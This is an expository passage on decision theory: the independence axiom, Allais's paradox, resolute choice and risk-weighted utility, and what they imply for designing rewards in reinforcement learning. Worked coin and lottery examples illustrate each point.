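Suppose an agent gets R with probability 1−p and otherwise chooses between P and Q. By the fresh-start premise, it takes P exactly when it would take P in a direct choice against Q. If the agent instead chooses before the chance event, its options are pP + (1−p)R and pQ + (1−p)R. These options lead to the same results as choosing afterwards, so it must choose the same way. It therefore prefers the first option to the second exactly when it prefers P to Q, which is independence. If its preferences also satisfy continuity, it must maximise expected utility.

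### A plan that reverses itself

The earlier problem with a coin and a choice shows what happens to an agent that violates independence. The coin pays 0 or 1, the agent then picks 0 or 1, and the objective is J = mean − 3 × variance. The best plan is to pick the opposite of the coin, which guarantees a return of 1, so J = 1.

Once the coin has landed, no risk remains. Each option leads to a certain return, and J is simply that return.

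| Coin pays | J from now on if the agent picks 0 | J from now on if it picks 1 | Best plan made before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | pick 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | pick 0 |

After a coin worth 1, the plan requires picking 0, but a fresh evaluation favours picking 1. An agent that re-evaluates after either result always picks 1, and this policy has J = 0.75 when measured from the start. By pursuing J at every step, the agent gets a worse J than it would have by following the plan.

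The reversal comes from the part of the variance that lies between the two branches. If m₀ and m₁ are the mean returns after each coin result, and J₀ and J₁ are the values of J from then on, then

J = ½J₀ + ½J₁ − ¾(m₁ − m₀)².

The last term depends on both branches together, so re-evaluating within one branch leaves it out. A linear objective has no such term because its value is a weighted sum with one part per branch. Choosing the best continuation after each history therefore also produces the best overall plan.

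An agent that foresees its own reversal may pay to prevent it. Economists call such an agent *sophisticated*, and call an agent *naive* if it makes plans without noticing that it will abandon them. Here the sophisticated agent expects to end up with J = 0.75, so it pays a fee of 0.1 to lock in the original plan and get 0.9 for certain. It could have gotten 1 for certain by following the same plan without paying.

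*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers this kind of loss the best argument against such preferences, because it leaves the agent worse off however the chance events turn out. The critic need not assume that the agent should care about J as measured at one moment rather than another.

The coin problem also raises a difficulty unrelated to re-evaluation. The plan that is best under mean minus variance turns down a free reward after a coin worth 1, so it does worse than "always pick 1" half the time and never does better. This violates *state-wise dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if its result is at least as good in every case and better in some case. Most critics of expected utility accept this principle. If more return is always better, the example is a stronger argument against mean minus variance than for independence.

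### Allais's choices

The economist Maurice Allais proposed a less vulnerable counterexample in 1953. Someone chooses between lotteries A and B and then, in a separate problem, between C and D. Each lottery is decided by drawing one of 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
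| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

Many people choose B, the certain million, over A, and then choose C, which has a slightly smaller chance than D of a much larger prize. A and B differ only on tickets 90 to 100, where A pays the same as C and B pays the same as D. No score u for amounts of money can produce both choices, because preferring B requires 0.11u($1m) > 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and preferring C requires the reverse inequality.

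Howard Raiffa's 1968 version, which Lotito describes, turns this into a planning problem. An urn contains 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. Drawing an orange ball brings a fixed prize, and drawing a white one brings a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. At 8:55 someone announces what they will choose if the ball is white, at 9:00 they draw a white ball, and at 9:05 they choose. Raiffa asks whether the choice at 9:05 should depend on the prize for an orange ball, and whether the announcement should differ from the choice. If the orange prize is $1 million, the options at 8:55 are A and B, and if it is nothing, they are C and D. Anyone who answers no to both questions cannot choose both B and C, because whatever they prefer at 9:05 would contradict one of the two announcements.

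The statistician Leonard Savage at first made Allais's choices but later decided they were an error. He compared them to buying a car for $2,134.56 and adding a radio because the total of $2,228.41 hardly seems different, although the buyer would never pay $93.85 for a radio if they already owned the car. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) builds on this example and concludes that preferences like Allais's are irrational because, in some decision tree, they lead to mistakes that the agent could have foreseen.

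Hammond contrasts this with a proposal by Itzhak Gilboa, who calls behaviour irrational only if the person would want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that test, Savage's first choices were irrational, but it is not irrational to understand the analysis and still prefer B and C.

One could also say that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. This is the redescription strategy from the discussion of fairness. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that someone might care only about the money and still choose B and C, and that such a person isn't obviously irrational.

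### Risks that are already over

Machina rejects the fresh-start premise. Lotito quotes him as saying that a risk the agent has already run is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant. On this view, the agent should keep evaluating the whole original distribution, including the branches that did not occur.

In the coin problem, such an agent compares complete policies even after the coin has paid 1. Picking 0 completes a policy that always returns 1, with J = 1, while picking 1 completes a policy that returns 1 or 2, with J = 0.75. The agent therefore picks 0, as planned, and has no reason to give up reward for a commitment.

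But the agent's choice depends on money it never received. If both sides of the coin had paid 1, always picking 1 would have guaranteed a return of 2, and the agent should have picked 1. In both versions the coin has paid 1 and the agent faces the same two options. A defender of independence will ask why the payment on the other side of the coin should matter.

For some goals there is a good answer, because the other branch also occurs. In the earlier example of depositing material on a surface, suppose the first layer is randomly 0 or 1 units thick and the machine then adds 0 or 1 more. Adding nothing to a thick first layer makes sense because other components actually have thin ones. The engineer's preference for components that are alike violates independence when stated for a single component, but it need not when stated for whole batches, as with scores for several runs. Someone who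 makes the choice only once has no other components to match, so they cannot use this defence.

### Keeping to the plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed *resolute choice* in 1990. A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers something else. In the coin problem, it picks 0 after the coin gives 1, and achieves J = 1. Lotito regards resolute choice as substantially equivalent to Machina's approach, since the two agents act alike. But Machina's agent still prefers to pick 0, while McClennen's picks 0 against its present preference.

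A reinforcement learning agent can easily be resolute. If training selects a whole policy by its value from the start of the run, and the agent then follows that policy, it never makes the comparison that would cause a reversal. Training that instead selects each action by applying J to the returns still possible from that point produces the agent that re-evaluates.

Commitment has several costs:

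- In the coin problem, the committed agent gives up a certain extra 1 in half of all runs. Its average return is 1 instead of 1.5.
- Its behaviour depends on when the problem began. If a second agent takes over after the coin has paid 1 and plans from there, it picks 1.
- Whoever makes the plan must know the branches that might not occur, because the best action in one branch can depend on the others.

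A designer can sometimes build the commitment into a reward. The target-based score from the discussion of variance, G − 3(G − 1)², gives a return of 1 a score of 1 and a return of 2 a score of −1. An agent with this reward prefers, both before and after the toss, to pick 0 if the coin yields 1. It satisfies independence and needs no resolve to follow its plan. This works only if some deterministic policy is best, so it cannot make an agent toss a fair coin for a parcel and accept the result.

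*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* uses resolute choice in a general reply to Hammond. It argues that if the agent values a low-risk prospect for its own sake, re-evaluating serves its ends at each moment, and nobody has shown that the agent is irrational. If the agent values only results, paying to bind itself is a mistake, which it can avoid by following its plan without paying. In both cases, the agent does not have to adopt independence.

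A drawback of valuing prospects for their own sake is that dominance may fail too. In the paper's example, someone tosses a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy, and could add extra candy if the friend on the left wins. A person who cares strongly about equal chances may refuse to add it, even though nobody would lose anything.

The reply works better for Allais's choices than for the coin problem. After a white ball, a reasonable person might choose the gamble on $5 million over the certain $1 million, so keeping to a plan that includes the gamble is not a clear mistake. After the coin yields 1, keeping to the plan means taking a certain 1 instead of a certain 2. If the agent values only results and prefers more to less, keeping to the plan avoids one sure loss by accepting another.

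Hill (2020) challenges the planning argument differently, arguing that the standard formulation of dynamic consistency is wrong and that a better one removes the conflict with non-expected utility. Hill's main example involves unknown probabilities, whereas the agents considered here know the probabilities.

### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), gives up independence but keeps state-wise dominance. Buchak's agent starts from the utility of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If the possible results have utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the value is

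u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where pᵢ is the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Ordinary expected utility has r(p) = p. With r(p) = p², a one-half chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it, so the agent is cautious even if its utility is proportional to money.

This function can produce Allais's choices. Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², lottery A is worth 0.99² + 0.1² ≈ 0.99 and B is worth 1, so the agent chooses B. C is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and D is worth 0.11² ≈ 0.012, so the agent chooses C.

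In the coin problem, the same r and a utility equal to the return give a different best plan from mean minus variance.

| Policy | Possible returns | Risk-weighted value | Mean − 3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Pick the opposite | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the coin | 0 or 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Always pick 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Buchak's agent plans to pick 1 after either result and still wants to when the time comes, so it neither reverses its plan nor turns down free reward. Its ranking is nonlinear, however, so no reward on histories can reproduce it. The policy that chooses "always pick 1" with probability 0.73 and "copy the coin" otherwise is worth about 1, and so is "pick the opposite". An even mixture of these two policies is worth only about 0.93.

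This agent reverses its choice again in Raiffa's problem. When an orange ball also pays $1 million, the agent announces that it will take the certain million if it draws a white ball. Once it has drawn a white ball, it values the 10/11 chance of $5 million at (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 and the certain million at 1, so it wants to gamble. Risk-weighted utility therefore still needs an account of planning, such as resolute choice.

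Buchak argues for allowing different functions r because people may reasonably pursue the same ends with different degrees of caution. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* illustrates this with the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all equally. Its desire for cookies does not seem to settle whether it should give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100. An expected utility maximiser can also refuse the gamble if its utility function is concave enough, so the example supports tolerating caution more clearly than it supports violating independence.

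### Positions in reinforcement learning

Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions that goals must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They acknowledge that independence made early readers sceptical of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but find the intuition behind the axiom powerful. They also discuss experiments in which people's choices violate the theory, and reply that expressing a goal differs from how people behave when pursuing it. That reply works for someone like Savage, who changed his mind. It is less convincing for a person who has thought about Allais's problem and still wants B and C, because they would tell a designer that preference.

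*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the hypothesis as one of the field's dogmas and cites Allais's paradox as evidence that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That claim is too broad, because a concave utility of the return is sensitive to risk and satisfies independence. Independence rules out only the kinds of risk sensitivity that scoring individual runs cannot capture.

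A later reply, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), takes its counterexamples from biology. An organism has to regulate its temperature, acidity and salt balance while looking for food. The paper accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number, and that the state can absorb weights that vary with context. It objects that each drive is a limit to respect rather than a quantity to maximise, and that limits on expected totals violate independence, as in the constrained problems discussed earlier. The best policy may then have to be random, such as foraging with probability one half.

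That argument depends on the limits applying to averages. An animal that overheats in one life dies in that life, even if it would have stayed cool in others. Whether an animal breaks a limit that applies within each life depends only on that single run, so a reward with memory can penalise breaking it. An animal can also forage for half of each day without randomising between days.

*Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2022) argues for agents with several explicit rewards. It responds to *Reward Is Enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that maximising reward is sufficient to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. It also argues that a single reward is too risky a basis for general AI that must respect human values. Having several rewards does not by itself violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that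 must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. As with fairness, a reward with memory can express this goal if the designer scores each trip and then averages the scores, but generally not if the designer averages over trips before scoring.

Subramani and colleagues treat the matter as a choice of tools and compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. How much a designer gains from the more expressive ones depends partly on whether the designer has, and stands by, preferences that violate the axioms. However, Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods efficiently in general.

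They also point out that many methods for learning a reward from human feedback assume a Markov reward. If people's judgements follow Allais's pattern, adding memory to such a method will not make the learned reward fit those judgements. The method has to treat one of the two choices in the pattern as an error, whether or not the person would agree.

Abel and Ho observe that Markov rewards have been popular less for what they can express than for how well they suit dynamic programming. When a goal satisfies independence, a planner can improve each branch without considering the rest. This gives designers a practical reason to prefer such goals, even if other goals are equally rational.
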